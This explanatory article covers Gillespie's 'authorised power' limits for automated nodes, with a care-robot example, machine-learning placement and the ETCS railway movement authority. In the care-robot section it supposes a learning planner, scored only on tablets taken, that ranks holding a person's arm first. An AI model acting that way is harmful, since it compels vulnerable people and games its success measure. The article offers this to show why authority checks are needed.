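# Limiting what an automated node may do without referring to a higher node or a human

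## What does it mean to limit a machine's authorised power?

Engineers who build a machine to act on its own must decide which actions it may take alone and which it must refer to someone else. One way is to arrange the machine's parts and its users in a chain of command and give each part a fixed range of actions. Tony Gillespie, an engineer and visiting professor at University College London (UCL), calls that range the part's authorised power.

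Cruise control and satnavs are simple examples of how a machine's authority can be limited. Gillespie compared them in *How to engineer self-driving cars with risk and responsibility in mind*, an October 2020 article for the engineering magazine E&T, which the website Self Driving Cars 360 reposted. A driver who switches on cruise control gives it authority to act on its own decisions to speed up or slow down until the driver takes that authority back. A satnav also reaches a decision, arguably a harder one because it has to compare whole routes, but it can only recommend one. The driver alone has the authority to follow or ignore the recommendation.

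Deciding on an action is therefore different from having the authority to take it. The difference matters more in a case from the same article, in which an autonomous car on a two-way road is behind a car that is overtaking a parked one while a stream of traffic comes the other way. The autonomous car can stop and fall further behind schedule, or it can follow, which may mean breaking the speed limit. Software can rank these options, but the ranking doesn't determine whether the car may break a speed limit without asking anyone, or who is accountable if it crashes. Gillespie proposes building the division between decision and authority into the car's design, so that both questions have an answer before the car reaches the road.

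### The definition

Gillespie calls each part a node, a term from 4D/RCS, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) control architecture for unmanned military vehicles. In *4D/RCS*, Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002) define a node as a unit that processes sensor data, keeps a model of its surroundings, makes predictions and plans, and carries out tasks. A node can be a machine, a human or a mixture of the two.

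*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (Gillespie, 2022) describes a hierarchy in which each node reports to exactly one node on the level above. The higher node sets the lower node's tasks and receives any problems the lower node cannot settle. One human at the top, the "Team Leader", is responsible for the whole system's actions. The arrangement resembles a company in which a manager has defined powers, can delegate them, and refers decisions that exceed them to the next level up.

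Gillespie defines authorised power as the range of actions a node may take "without referring to a superior node", with "no other actions being allowed".

The first half of the definition lets the node act within the range without anybody's consent and choose among its options by any method, including one whose results its designers cannot predict. The second half forbids every action outside the range, including those nobody thought to list. Without it, the definition would list only what a node need not ask about and leave the status of everything else unclear.

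One of Gillespie's examples is a robot that cares for an elderly person at home. The robot may offer an approved medicine and, if the person refuses, offer it again five minutes later. It may not make the person take it, which would legally be assault. Because the robot's range is closed, it may do only what is on its list of authorised actions, so designers do not have to foresee and forbid every form of compulsion, such as holding the person's arm or hiding the tablet in food. After several refusals, the robot alerts a human, because the next step takes medical judgement.

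Express prohibitions are still useful because a range such as "use any idle equipment" is broad, and a superior may want to exclude parts of it, for instance because a more important task needs the same equipment. Gillespie therefore wants the authority check, which tests a chosen action against the node's limit just before the node acts, to cover what the node must not do as well as what it may do.

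Even with "no other actions being allowed", a node's range of actions can change. The next level up may temporarily widen or narrow it, and the Team Leader can tighten the limits on a node whose behaviour looks untrustworthy. The node cannot widen its own range. When it lacks the authority for an action, it has to look for new information, refer the decision to a node that has the authority, or fall back on a preset fail-safe action.

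### From military command to cars and teams

An army already works by graded authority, and Albus and colleagues designed 4D/RCS to fit that structure. They combined NIST's earlier Real-time Control System with a German "4-D" method of machine vision, and described the result for a US Army programme on robotic ground vehicles. Their example is a battalion with eight levels, ranging from controllers that send a new output to each motor every 5 milliseconds to a headquarters that plans 24 hours ahead. Every unit takes tasks from the unit above and splits them into smaller tasks for the units below, and every agent in it, human or machine, has "a well-defined set of duties and responsibilities". Human operators can intervene at several levels, for example to "authorize the use of weapons".

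The need for such authorisation is clearest for lethal force. Gillespie writes in the E&T article that human authorisation of lethal action is an inherent part of military architectures, with criteria derived from international humanitarian law. In 2019 the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the US think tank CNAS.

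*Systems Engineering for Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Gillespie, 2019) put this body of law into engineering terms, with a detailed worked example of the limits that current international law places on lethal autonomous weapons. Gillespie, who advises the UN meetings on such weapons, used the book's definition of authorised power in later work. 4D/RCS had set out who commands whom and what each unit is for, and authorised power added an explicit limit on what each node may do without referring to a higher node or a human.

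In 2020, Gillespie and Steve Hailes, also of UCL, moved to civilian machines with a paper on cars in *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*. They treated the owner, the driver, the car and its subsystems as nodes, and examined whether each has the authority to act on its own decisions. Gillespie's 2022 paper deals with teams in which software keeps reassigning work between people and machines as conditions change. If a limit belonged to a task, it would move with the task, perhaps to a node unfit to hold it. Gillespie therefore ties limits to a node's fixed position in the hierarchy, and requires the level above to authorise any transfer of work.

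### Capability, permission, automation level and approval

Four more familiar ideas lie close to authorised power, and it is easy to take one of them for it.

A node's capability is what it could do without restrictions. Albus and colleagues give every 4D/RCS node a "command vocabulary", the set of named tasks it can perform. A vehicle's vocabulary includes driving to a given point, reconnoitring a route and hiding from an enemy. An armed vehicle might have the subsystems to load, aim and fire a weapon, while the authority to fire stays with a human operator. The subtitle of Gillespie's article *Good Practice for the Development of Autonomous Weapons*, in the *RUSI Journal*, makes the same contrast between "the Art of the Acceptable" and "the Art of the Possible".

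A better machine-learning model may make a node more capable, but the node's authorised power stays the same until a superior changes it. Gillespie relies on this when he allows learning algorithms in a node, because any plan the algorithm selects must still pass the authority check. A node may also have full authority for a task it does badly, since the limit on its authority doesn't measure its competence.

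Security engineers have good reason to start with access permission, which concerns what a node can reach, such as files, tools, accounts or other machines. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), on delegation to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software), notes that it is hard to constrain everything an agent might do and easier to constrain the resources it can use. But access to one resource can allow very different actions. For example, a system that recommends a firewall change needs different authority from one that deploys it, even if both work with the same firewall (*Accountable partial understanding*, 2026). Similarly, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme, SAGA, that separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of whatever the caller then requests.

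*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends permissions that name the operation as well as the resource, for example read-only access to specific rows of a dataset. A permission this specific resembles a limited form of authorised power, but it lacks the duty to refer. An ordinary access control can refuse a request without passing it on, whereas a node must refer any action outside its authorised power to a higher node or a human for a decision.

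An automation level is a single label for a whole system, and there are many scales of such levels. Gillespie surveys them in *Automated control and autonomy*, a chapter of the 2019 book, including scales from the road, space and maritime industries, NATO and the US Department of Defense. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a human selects the targets and initiates every attack, and each later level gives more of this work to a program.

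A single label describes a system poorly when its parts differ in authority. *The Problem of Autonomy* (2020) classes cruise control as automated rather than autonomous, because the driver supervises it and remains in active control. That is a fair description of the car as a whole, but cruise control acts on its own decisions within its narrow job, while the satnav on the same dashboard has no authority over the car. Authority can also vary within an organisation's use of AI. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one respondent who works on driver-assistance software described AI tools as having low authority over system architecture, moderate authority over building components, and growing authority over reworking individual modules.

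The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland also reject autonomy levels. Their 2022 report on automated vehicles, as Gillespie reads it, treats the levels as legally meaningless: a vehicle is either autonomous or not, and different laws apply in each case. This only partly supports Gillespie's approach. The commissions replaced a scale with a single yes-or-no classification of the whole vehicle, while authorised power sets a separate limit for every node inside it. The two can coexist, since a legally autonomous car will still contain parts with very different limits.

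Limiting authorised power differs from requiring human approval of every action. At one level of Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, a program selects targets and a human approves each attack beforehand. This is conceivable for attacks, which are few and grave, but impossible for a 4D/RCS motor controller that issues 200 outputs a second. With authorised power, somebody approves a range of actions once, and the node then acts within it many times. Gillespie accepts that the Team Leader cannot query every decision, and asks instead for triggers that bring the human in before certain types of critical action.

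Institutions have long delegated in this way, by approving rules rather than each act under them, and *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes the same for AI agents. An agent would act freely inside a "delegation envelope", ask at its boundary, and escalate or abstain outside it. Gillespie's definition has no boundary zone, so every action is either within the node's authority or outside it. Requiring approval for every action is the extreme case, in which the node has no authorised power and refers everything, as the satnav already does when it comes to steering the car.

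### The two claims

Gillespie rests two claims on the definition, and the value of the whole scheme turns on them.

Gillespie argues that limits on nodes can make a system trustworthy, using NIST's definition of trustworthiness as the demonstrable likelihood that a system performs as its designers intended under any set of conditions. Learning software makes this hard to demonstrate because its behaviour is hard to predict. But if no node can act outside its range, the limits of all the nodes together restrict what the system can do, whatever its software outputs, and engineers can state that restriction in testable terms. Gillespie claims only that such a system is trustworthy "for defined conditions". The argument so far rests on the design of the architecture. 4D/RCS has run on real vehicles, but the 2022 paper applies authorised power to human-machine teams only in outline, through examples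 such as the care robot and a planetary rover, and Gillespie writes that the architecture needs sample scenarios to check its practical validity.

Gillespie also concedes that the scheme places "the onus for safety on the person who specifies" what a node must refer upward. Gillespie considers this work manageable when the specification covers one function within one node. It gets harder near the top of the hierarchy, where the limits have to capture what a society or a court would call reasonable, and engineers need lawyers and social scientists to help write the rule. An error in the specification is hard to catch, because the authority check compares an action with the limit as written. Suppose the specifier lets the care robot offer a refused medicine again after five minutes, but forgets to state how many refusals should bring in a human. The robot will keep offering the medicine every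 five minutes without exceeding its authorised power.

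## How does a node decide whether to act or refer?

A node checks its authority last, after it has interpreted its sensor signals, predicted the results of several plans and ranked those plans. A mistake in any of these steps carries through to the check, so a node with a well-written limit can still make the wrong decision.

### The parts of a node

Every node in 4D/RCS has the same internal layout, whether it steers a wheel or commands a battalion. Albus and colleagues divide each node's work among four processes that share a knowledge database.

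Sensory processing detects, measures and classifies objects and events. It has to do this indirectly, because sensors pick up only the effects of the state of the world. In the notation of 4D/RCS,

y = H(x, u, η)

where y is the sensor signal, x the state of the world, u the node's own action and η sensor noise. When a vehicle bounces over rough ground, for example, its own motion blurs the camera image of a tree that is standing still. The node has to work backwards from y to an estimate of x.

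World modelling keeps that estimate up to date by predicting what the sensors should pick up next and correcting the estimate when the signals differ from the prediction. It also simulates possible plans to predict the state each would produce.

Value judgement rates the cost, risk and benefit of those predicted results, and the reliability of the information. These ratings can change quickly. For a military vehicle, the cost of taking an open road rises when contact with the enemy becomes likely, so one new report can send the vehicle through the woods instead.

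The behaviour generator proposes plans, picks one using the scores and issues commands to the nodes below or, at the bottom of the hierarchy, to the motors. The knowledge database holds the maps, images, lists of objects and rules that all four processes use. In Gillespie's version, nodes on the same level share a database.

The same layout can describe a human node. Gillespie points out that sensory processing, value judgement and behaviour generation match Jens Rasmussen's three-part model of human decision-making, so a designer can replace a human node with a machine, or the reverse, without redrawing the hierarchy.

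In the 2002 design, a node finds its plan by a simple search. The behaviour generator proposes a tentative plan, the world model predicts the result and value judgement scores it. The node keeps the plan if it scores higher than the best so far, and continues searching until the planning period ends. No step in this loop checks whether the node has the authority to carry out the winning plan. Its superior's command sets limits as constraints, such as a speed limit or the boundaries of a corridor. If the node lacks the knowledge, resources or conditions to perform a task, it turns the task down and sends its superior an error message, "can't do because of condition xyz". Gillespie adds lack of authority as a reason to turn down a task, even one the node could perform.

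### The procedure

*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* includes the authority check in this process. The superior node sends a task with criteria for success, and the node first checks that the task itself is within its authorised power. It then draws up plans, predicts N sets of consequences, and compares the work each plan needs with the available resources. Value judgement ranks the remaining M options (M ≤ N), using criteria from the superior or the knowledge database.

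The behaviour generator compares the top-ranked plan with the node's authorised power. If the plan passes, the node acts on it and sends instructions to the nodes below. Otherwise, the behaviour generator tries the next plan. If no plan passes, the node takes its fail-safe action, rejects the task and informs its superior, which reconsiders its own options by the same steps. If the superior has no acceptable option either, the problem goes up another level, and eventually to the responsible human.

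In pseudocode:

```
handle(task):
    if task is outside the node's authorised power:
        refer task to superior; stop

    update world model from sensors
    predict the consequences of N plans
    keep the M acceptable plans and rank them, best first

    for each plan in ranked order:
        if plan is within the node's authorised power:
            carry out plan; stop

    take fail-safe action
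    inform superior, which runs handle() on its own task
    # at the top, the responsible human decides
```

The step that sends back an unauthorised task is an inference from how Gillespie treats a task for which no plan passes the node's check. The node needs to check the task and the plan separately because a permitted task can be carried out by forbidden means. For example, the care robot is authorised to give an elderly person their evening medicine, but not to use every means of getting them to swallow it.

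Many referrals can be resolved without reaching the human. The team that Gillespie describes has five levels: the responsible human, that human's interface, a manager that assigns tasks, managers for the individual tasks, and the people and machines that do the work. Suppose two task managers need the same truck on the same afternoon, and neither may take it from the other. The manager above them has a model of all the tasks, and can move one deadline or find another truck. If it can't do either, the interface must clearly describe the problem to the human and present the options that the lower nodes considered.

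Because the node works down its list until an option passes, it can also settle for a poor plan without referring a better one. Suppose the autonomous car behind the overtaking car ranks following above stopping because it is late, but needs the driver's consent to cross the centre line. Following fails the check and stopping passes, so the car stops without asking the driver, who might have consented. A specifier who wants the car to ask has to say so in the referral rule. Gillespie partly allows for this by suggesting that when a learning system ranks the options, the superior may need to confirm the order before the node acts.

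Fast reactions also need separate treatment. In 4D/RCS the behaviour generator contains executors, which carry out the plan and correct small errors. If an error goes out of range, the executor drops the plan and switches to a preset emergency action while the planner makes a new plan. Albus and colleagues designed this switch to be immediate, so the executor has no time to rank alternatives. The specifier must therefore make sure beforehand that each emergency action lies within the node's authorised power.

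The limit that the check uses can change after the designer sets it. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) distinguishes authority that a team allocates while it is working from constraints on authority that its structure imposes. Gillespie's procedure uses both, since a superior may temporarily change a node's designed limit if the superior's own predictions allow. The check has to use the limit in force at that moment, so a superior that predicts badly can widen a subordinate's authority at the wrong time.

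### Three responses to a lack of authority

Seeking information, one of the three responses open to a node that lacks authority, helps when the limit depends on a fact the node does not yet know. For example, a car might be allowed to pass a parked van only if it can see 100 metres of clear road (an invented figure). If the van blocks the view, the car can edge forward until its sensors cover that distance. The new reading may bring the plan within the car's authority or rule the plan out. Edging forward is also an action, so the car needs authority for it. For other limits, information makes no difference. The care robot may not force medicine on a person who refuses it, however much it learns about the person's health.

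Referral sends a decision to a node with the authority to make it. In the article reposted by Self Driving Cars 360, this node may be the driver, "but not necessarily". The 2022 paper sets a stricter route, in which each node has exactly one superior and a problem moves up one level at a time. Referring the problem directly to the driver would be quicker, but moving it up level by level gives every node in between a chance to solve it and keeps trivial questions away from the human.

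A node takes a fail-safe action when it can find no permitted plan. The examples in 4D/RCS are stopping and taking cover, which are meant to allow time for replanning. A node can also refer as well as taking a fail-safe action, and Gillespie's procedure requires both when every plan fails.

This order of events has a precedent in 4D/RCS, the architecture designed by Albus and colleagues. Each node first tries to correct an error itself, then takes an emergency action, and then makes a new plan. Higher nodes change tactics only if all of that fails, and the system may ask a human operator for help at any level. A node in the original architecture therefore passes a problem up because it has failed to solve it, while Gillespie's scheme also requires a node that is working perfectly to pass some decisions up.

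### The care robot, step by step

Gillespie illustrates the procedure with a care robot for an elderly person in an ordinary home. A health care provider leases out, maintains and updates the robot. The elderly person instructs the robot and is therefore what Gillespie calls the Team Leader. An interface one level down has to recognise the person's speech and emotions. Below that, a task manager keeps in touch with medical and emergency services.

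Gillespie sets the gap between offers of a refused medicine at five minutes, but doesn't say after how many refusals the node should refer to a human. The other figures in the example below are invented. The tablet is due at 18:00, the task is to have the person take it by 19:00, and the specifier has set the limit at three refusals.

At 18:00 the person refuses for the first time. The robot predicts the results of four plans, so N is 4.

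| Plan | Predicted chance that the person takes the tablet by 19:00 | Authority check after refusals 1 and 2 | Authority check after refusal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the person's arm and give the tablet | 90% | Fails | Fails |
| Hide the tablet in food | 80% | Fails | Fails |
| Offer the tablet again in five minutes | 40% | Passes | Fails |
| Wait until morning | 0% | Not ranked | Not ranked |

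Waiting until morning would miss the deadline, so three plans are left to rank and M is 3. Holding the person's arm ranks first because value judgement has scored the plans only on whether the person takes the tablet. That plan fails the check because the robot has no authority to use force. Hiding the tablet also fails. Offering the tablet again passes, and the robot does so at 18:05. The person refuses, so the robot repeats the same steps and offers it again at 18:10.

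After the third refusal, the robot has made all the offers it may make alone, so offering the tablet again is also ruled out and no plan is left. The robot stops offering the tablet and alerts a human who can make a medical judgement. Gillespie calls this alert the fail-safe mode, so here the fail-safe action is also the referral.

The check matters when a planner produces a plan that a sensible designer would not have given the robot, such as holding somebody's arm. A learning system might produce such a plan if its only measure of success were the number of tablets taken.

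The robot also has to decide what to put in the alert. According to Gillespie, it must compare the person's condition with what it expected to work out what kind of help to request, and consider which information is confidential. Three refusals of a vitamin pill call for a different message from three refusals of a heart drug by someone whose pulse has become irregular.

The example also fits the general procedure imperfectly. Nodes are supposed to pass an unsolved problem up to the responsible human, but here that human is the elderly person, who has just refused three times. Passing the medical question from node to node would never reach a doctor or nurse, so the specifier must name a recipient outside the hierarchy in the referral rule. It is also odd to make a frail patient answer for the robot's actions when the provider leases and updates it.

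### Where machine learning may go

The robot would need machine learning for much of this, such as telling a refusal from a joke. Gillespie accepts learning in every part of a node except the behaviour generator.

A learning system in the world model or in value judgement produces a prediction, a plan or a ranking. A plan becomes one of the N options and is compared with those from conventional software. Gillespie reasons that because the winning plan must still pass the authority check, the learning system can be unpredictable without giving the node any new authority. His example is a system that watches outside conditions and warns that an approaching snowstorm will probably delay deliveries. A false warning may lead to a worse schedule, but the scheduling node still isn't allowed to exceed its limit.

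Learning in the behaviour generator would be different because no later step would catch its mistakes. If the comparison changed with experience, a plan that failed in January might pass in June, even though the limit was the same. Gillespie writes that AI "will always generate a solution", and he wants a later step that can reject it. That last step has to be deterministic, meaning that the same plan and limit always give the same answer. Engineers can then test the check before installation, and investigators can work out afterwards why an action passed, provided nobody has tampered with the check.

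This rule is stricter than the one in 4D/RCS, the architecture Gillespie started from. He recounts that its designers first put learning only in the world models, then spread it to more parts of the node during a US defence research programme on ground robots. Breaking goals into tasks is the behaviour generator's job, and two of the designers, James Albus and Anthony Barbera, also proposed using AI to adjust the equations that do this. The 2002 design also lets experience modify a node's error-correction procedures. The designers wanted vehicles that could cope with rough terrain, whereas Gillespie wants to show a court or a regulator that a node could not have exceeded its limit.

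Gillespie makes one exception, allowing the behaviour generator to contain comparison tools built with AI techniques as long as thorough testing confirms that the tools do not evolve after installation. Freezing a tool keeps its answers from drifting but doesn't make them right. A frozen neural network that gives the wrong answer for one kind of plan will give it every time, and testers can try only a small share of the plans that a busy node might produce. Ordinary code that compares a speed with a maximum is far easier to verify, so there is little reason to use anything else for limits of that form.

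AI is more tempting to use near the top of the hierarchy, where checking an action means judging whether it is reasonable. Gillespie thought in 2022 that learning algorithms might one day withstand legal challenge in this role, but were unlikely to with the technology of the time. Models have since become much more capable, and so better at judging what is reasonable. But he objected because a safeguard should behave predictably, and greater capability doesn't by itself make a model predictable.

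Gillespie says that deciding whether to refer needs "intelligent AI analysis" of mostly uncertain data, because too many false alarms would destroy the human's trust. But the behaviour generator, which sends the referral, is the one part that is not allowed to learn. Both requirements can be met if the learning system only estimates how uncertain a prediction is, and fixed code in the behaviour generator compares that estimate with a threshold. The learning system still strongly influences which cases reach the human, because underestimating the uncertainty can keep a case below the threshold.

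Learned rankings have a similar influence. Suppose the care robot may call either a relative or a nurse, and its value judgement has learned to rank relatives higher because they answer faster. Both calls pass the check, so the check never corrects this ranking, even when the person needs a nurse. Gillespie recognises that values are often subjective and wants designers to confront the risk before adding learning to this part of the node.

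### When the world model is wrong

The procedure's most serious weakness is that it tests whether the predicted outcome of an action is within the node's authority, while safety depends on the actual outcome. If the node wrongly predicts that the outcome will exceed its authority, it makes a needless referral, and a superior can notice the mistake. If it wrongly predicts that the outcome will be within its authority, it acts, and nobody hears about the problem until the harm occurs.

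In *4-D/RCS*, the first version of the architecture, Albus (1997) wanted the larger army vehicles to be able to ford a stream 1 metre deep. Suppose a specifier makes this the limit, so the vehicle may cross on its own only if the water is no deeper than 1 metre. If the world model estimates the depth at 0.8 metres but the stream is really 1.3 metres deep, the plan passes the check and the vehicle drives into water it had no authority to enter.

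The node can decide better if it tracks its uncertainty. Suppose its depth estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If it estimates a depth of 0.8 metres, there is about a 16% chance that the water is deeper than 1 metre. Gillespie suggests that the N predictions could come from multiple simulations that cover the range of uncertainty in the world model. A specifier could then require that 99% of the simulated crossings stay within the limit. The plan would now fail, and the node would have to measure the depth again, find another route or refer. However, the vehicle could cross alone only where it estimated the depth at about 0.53 metres or less, so it would also refer many safe crossings.

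Simulations help only with errors that the model allows for, so they don't help if the node has classified the stream as a wet road. Albus and colleagues write that an intelligent system may mistake a wooden model for a real tank, or a camouflaged tank for a clump of bushes. They ask how the system can know whether an object in its database corresponds to anything outside, and answer, "It doesn't." It can only estimate a probability, which goes up when predictions based on the object come true and down when they fail. Above an upper threshold, the system accepts the object as real and acts accordingly. Unless the database also passes on how doubtful the object was, the authority check will treat the identification as certain.

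In Florida in 2016, a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing its path and hit the trailer at 74 mph, killing the driver, Joshua Brown. Autopilot was not a 4D/RCS node, but an authority check that relied on the same picture of the road would also have missed the truck and treated keeping to the lane as a permitted action.

The care robot could make a less noticeable mistake of the same kind. If the person has already taken the evening tablet from a kitchen drawer and the robot has no record of it, the robot is still authorised to offer one, and the person may take a double dose. Counting refusals would not prevent this, because a person who has forgotten the first tablet may well accept the second.

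Several features of the architecture reduce the danger. Sensory processing continually compares predictions with observations, which can expose an error before the node acts on it. Nodes on different levels model the same world, so a conflict between levels can reveal that one of the models is wrong. Gillespie warns, though, that such comparisons are difficult because the levels differ in detail and in how far ahead they plan. He suggests testing whether the models are consistent instead of expecting them to match. He also wants information from outside sources labelled with its origin and estimated reliability. Albus asked for much the same for sensor data in 1997.

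Nodes on the same level are less useful for catching each other's errors. They share a world model, so if one node has the depth of the stream wrong, its neighbours probably do too. The responsible human is more likely to notice, since Gillespie expects that person to have other sources of information, such as a phone or a direct view of the scene. But the human needs a reason to look, and a plan that passes the check doesn't provide one.

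Some of these problems are older than authorised power. In 1997 Albus wrote that only a few experimental laboratory systems had world models that could update fast enough for planning and control. Later versions of the architecture ran on real vehicles, yet in 2022 Gillespie still listed incomplete and inaccurate world models as an underlying research problem. He claims that his approach can identify the uncertainties and limit their effects "for specific cases". He thinks the best candidates are bounded systems, such as airports and distribution networks, where engineers can readily measure tasks and progress. For example, a scanner can check whether a parcel is on the truck before the node acts. The care robot has much vaguer evidence for judging whether a person who says "not now" means to take the tablet later.

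## How is a limit on authority written down?

The authority check can only compare a plan with a precisely stated limit. Fixed code can test "stay below 30 km/h" but not "drive safely". A vehicle could obey a speed limit and still drive into a river, so a useful limit restricts an action in several ways at once.

### The dimensions of a limit

A specifier can restrict a node along at least seven dimensions. The table's examples for type, size and reversibility come from *Toward a Science of Intent*, and the drone example is invented.

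| Dimension | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Type of action | An office agent may draft a message but not send it |
| Size | A travel-booking agent may accept a new fare up to 200 above the old one |
| Place | A train may run as far as a given marker |
| Duration | A patrol drone may fly for 30 minutes and must then land |
| Rate or running total | The care robot may offer a refused tablet every five minutes, up to three times |
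| Reversibility | A security agent may isolate an infected computer but not delete its data |
| Confidence required | An army vehicle may ford a stream only if 99% of simulated crossings stay within the depth limit |

The type of action is hard to specify because one everyday phrase can cover several actions. "Notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. *Toward a Science of Intent* therefore describes an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time. A limit that specifies all six can allow an agent to save a text as a draft but forbid it to email the same text.

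A limit on the size of each action should be paired with a limit on the running total. An agent that never accepts a fare difference above 200 can still spend 10,000 on fifty rebookings in an afternoon. One node can keep its own count, but when several nodes draw on the same budget, no node's own count includes all the spending.

Reversibility is also complicated, because undoing an action doesn't always undo its consequences. A security agent can reconnect an isolated computer in a second, but if that computer was relaying alarms from a hospital ward, the nurses will still have missed the alarms sent while it was disconnected.

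### Closed lists and prohibitions

A node must refer any unlisted action if its limit is written as a closed list of permitted actions, but may take that action if the limit is written as a list of prohibitions. Gillespie's definition of authorised power requires a closed list. A careful specifier can write either list to give the same result for every action they think of, so the choice matters for the actions that nobody thought of.

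Suppose whoever wrote the care robot's specification never considered visitors. At nine in the evening, a woman rings the bell and says she is the replacement night nurse. The robot is able to unlock the door.

Suppose a woman asks a patient's care robot to unlock the door. If the robot has a closed list of permitted actions and unlocking the door isn't on it, the robot calls the care provider while the woman waits outside. That delay may harm the patient if the woman is a nurse with an urgent injection. If the robot instead has a list of prohibitions, such as using force or hiding medicine in food, it lets her in because nothing on the list covers doors, which leaves the patient alone with her even if she is a thief.

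Either list can therefore lead to harm, but people find out about the gap at different times. A gap in the closed list leads to a phone call, so the provider can settle the matter that evening and add a rule about visitors the next day. If the gap is in the list of prohibitions, the node opens the door, and the provider may learn of the gap only from the police. This is a strong reason to prefer the closed list for a node that can do serious damage. However, a node with a closed list keeps asking about harmless things, a fault that *Toward a Science of Intent* calls "overclosure".

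A closed list also loses its advantage if its entries are too broad. If the list had included "assist visitors", the robot would have opened the door, just as it would have with a list of prohibitions.

### A mature case: the railway movement authority

The European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises trains across national borders, is an example of a closed limit developed over decades of engineering. Its central element is the movement authority, which the *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) from ERA, the EU's railway agency, defines as permission to run "to a specific location within the constraints of the infrastructure". On lines that use radio, a central safety unit called the radio block centre receives the positions of trains and sends out their authorities. The centre acts as the higher node, and the train with its driver as the node below.

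A movement authority consists of one or more sections of track. It usually finishes at an "end of authority", where the train must stop, but it can finish at a "limit of authority", which the train may approach at a set speed because new information should arrive before it gets there. A section may have a timer, and the train loses that section when the timer runs out. Engineers also allow for error beyond the end. The danger point is the furthest place the front of the train can reach without creating a hazard, and the overlap is a stretch of track that must stay empty in case the brakes perform worse than expected.

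The train also receives data on the gradients and speed limits ahead and on which trains the route can take. According to ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of its handbook for drivers, the train's authority ends at the nearest unsuitable point if the train is too heavy per axle or too large for part of the route, or has the wrong power system for it.

#### Enforcement by braking

A train cannot stop at once, so the on-board computer has to act well before the train reaches its limit. ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains the method. The computer works out the deceleration it can rely on at each speed v and position d:

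A_safe(v, d) = A_brake_safe(v) + A_gradient(d)

The first term on the right is the guaranteed deceleration from the emergency brake, and the second is the effect of the slope, which is negative downhill. The computer uses this equation several times a second to calculate the train's stopping distance. The calculation assumes the worst case for the error in measured speed and for how the train moves before the brakes take full effect.

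Suppose a train's measured speed is 40 metres per second, or 144 km/h (all figures in this example are invented). Its emergency brake normally slows it at 1.0 m/s², and a correction factor of 0.8 reduces this to a guaranteed 0.8 m/s². A downhill slope of 1 in 100 takes off about another 0.1, leaving 0.7 m/s². The measured speed may be 1 m/s too low, so the computer assumes 41 m/s.

- Distance while braking: 41² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,201 metres
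- Distance in the 4 seconds before the brakes take full effect: 41 × 4 = 164 metres
- Total: about 1,365 metres

The computer must command the emergency brake at least 1,365 metres before the location it protects. A calculation from the measured speed and normal brake performance, on level track and without the 4 seconds, would have given only 800 metres.

The driver gets several chances to brake first. The display indicates when to slow down, then shows the permitted speed falling, and then adds an audible warning. Some trains next apply the ordinary service brake automatically. If the train still reaches the last calculated point, the equipment will, in ERA's words, "bypass the human in charge". The agency calls this function a parachute, and says older systems that react only once a train has passed a red signal are like a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

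The correction factor builds the required confidence into the limit. Brake performance varies from one stop to the next, so the train operator calculates a deceleration that the train will achieve with a stated probability. Requiring more confidence lowers the guaranteed deceleration and makes the braking point earlier. The check remains a simple comparison of distances because engineers account for the uncertainty beforehand.

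The infrastructure manager, which runs the track, is responsible for supplying the target locations, slopes and certain national settings, and the train operator for the braking data. ETCS fixes other values for everyone, such as driver reaction times. ERA also separates the reliability of the brakes from that of the equipment that commands them. The equipment may fail to command the brakes when it should at most once per billion hours on average, but meeting that target doesn't ensure that a train with worn brakes will stop in time.

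The enforcement has had at least one gap. Where a train gets new information only at fixed points on the track, it must be able to creep up to a signal to learn that the signal has cleared. ETCS allows this at a low "release speed". The trade journal Signal+Draht (2012) pointed out, for an earlier version of the specification, that a train moving at this speed brakes only after it has passed a closed signal. If the danger point is too close to the signal, the train can run past that point and collide with another train.

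#### Extending and withdrawing the authority

*Semantic Support for Log Analysis of Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2014) describes how the control centre on a radio-controlled line receives the position of every train, determines a new movement authority and sends it. The on-board computer then recalculates its speed profile. As the trains in front clear the line, a train receives repeated extensions, so it can keep moving even though its authority always ends a few kilometres ahead.

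According to *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (2026), a movement authority can be extended but not revoked, and it can be shortened only with the train's cooperation. Caution is needed because the train in the example takes more than a kilometre to stop. If a centre cancelled the train's next 500 metres and gave them to another train, it would cause a collision. But in an emergency, ERA's handbook lets an emergency message shorten an authority, and an emergency stop message can brake the train to a standstill. Europe's Rail's *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026) describes a function that would let a signaller, the person who controls train movements, create an emergency area and stop selected trains.

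#### When something goes wrong

If a train passes its end of authority without permission, the equipment "trips" it, meaning it brakes the train to a stop. Under ERA's *Trip / Post Trip (TR)*, the driver is not responsible for the train's movement during the trip. Once the train has stopped, the driver acknowledges the trip and the emergency brake releases. The driver may reverse a short distance if there is an immediate danger, but needs a formal instruction from the signaller to continue forwards.

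If a train receives no radio message for a set time, it trips, applies its service brake or does nothing, depending on a national setting. A train that does nothing keeps the authority it already holds, which is tolerable only because that authority has an end.

Sometimes a train must pass its end of authority because equipment has failed. Under ERA's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)*, only the signaller may authorise this, by giving the driver a numbered instruction. The driver checks the speed limit and presses the override button, which works only when the train is below a set speed. The override ends after a set time or distance, once the train has passed the old end of authority, or when the train receives a new authority to proceed. During the override, the driver is fully responsible for driving the train.

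The train then usually continues in "staff responsible" mode. The driver has to check that the track ahead is clear, because the computer no longer can. The computer still enforces a maximum speed and distance, as ERA's *Staff responsible (SR)* explains, and trips the train if it goes too far. The system therefore replaces the detailed limit with a cruder one. Only isolation, in which the driver disconnects the equipment from the brakes, removes the limit completely.

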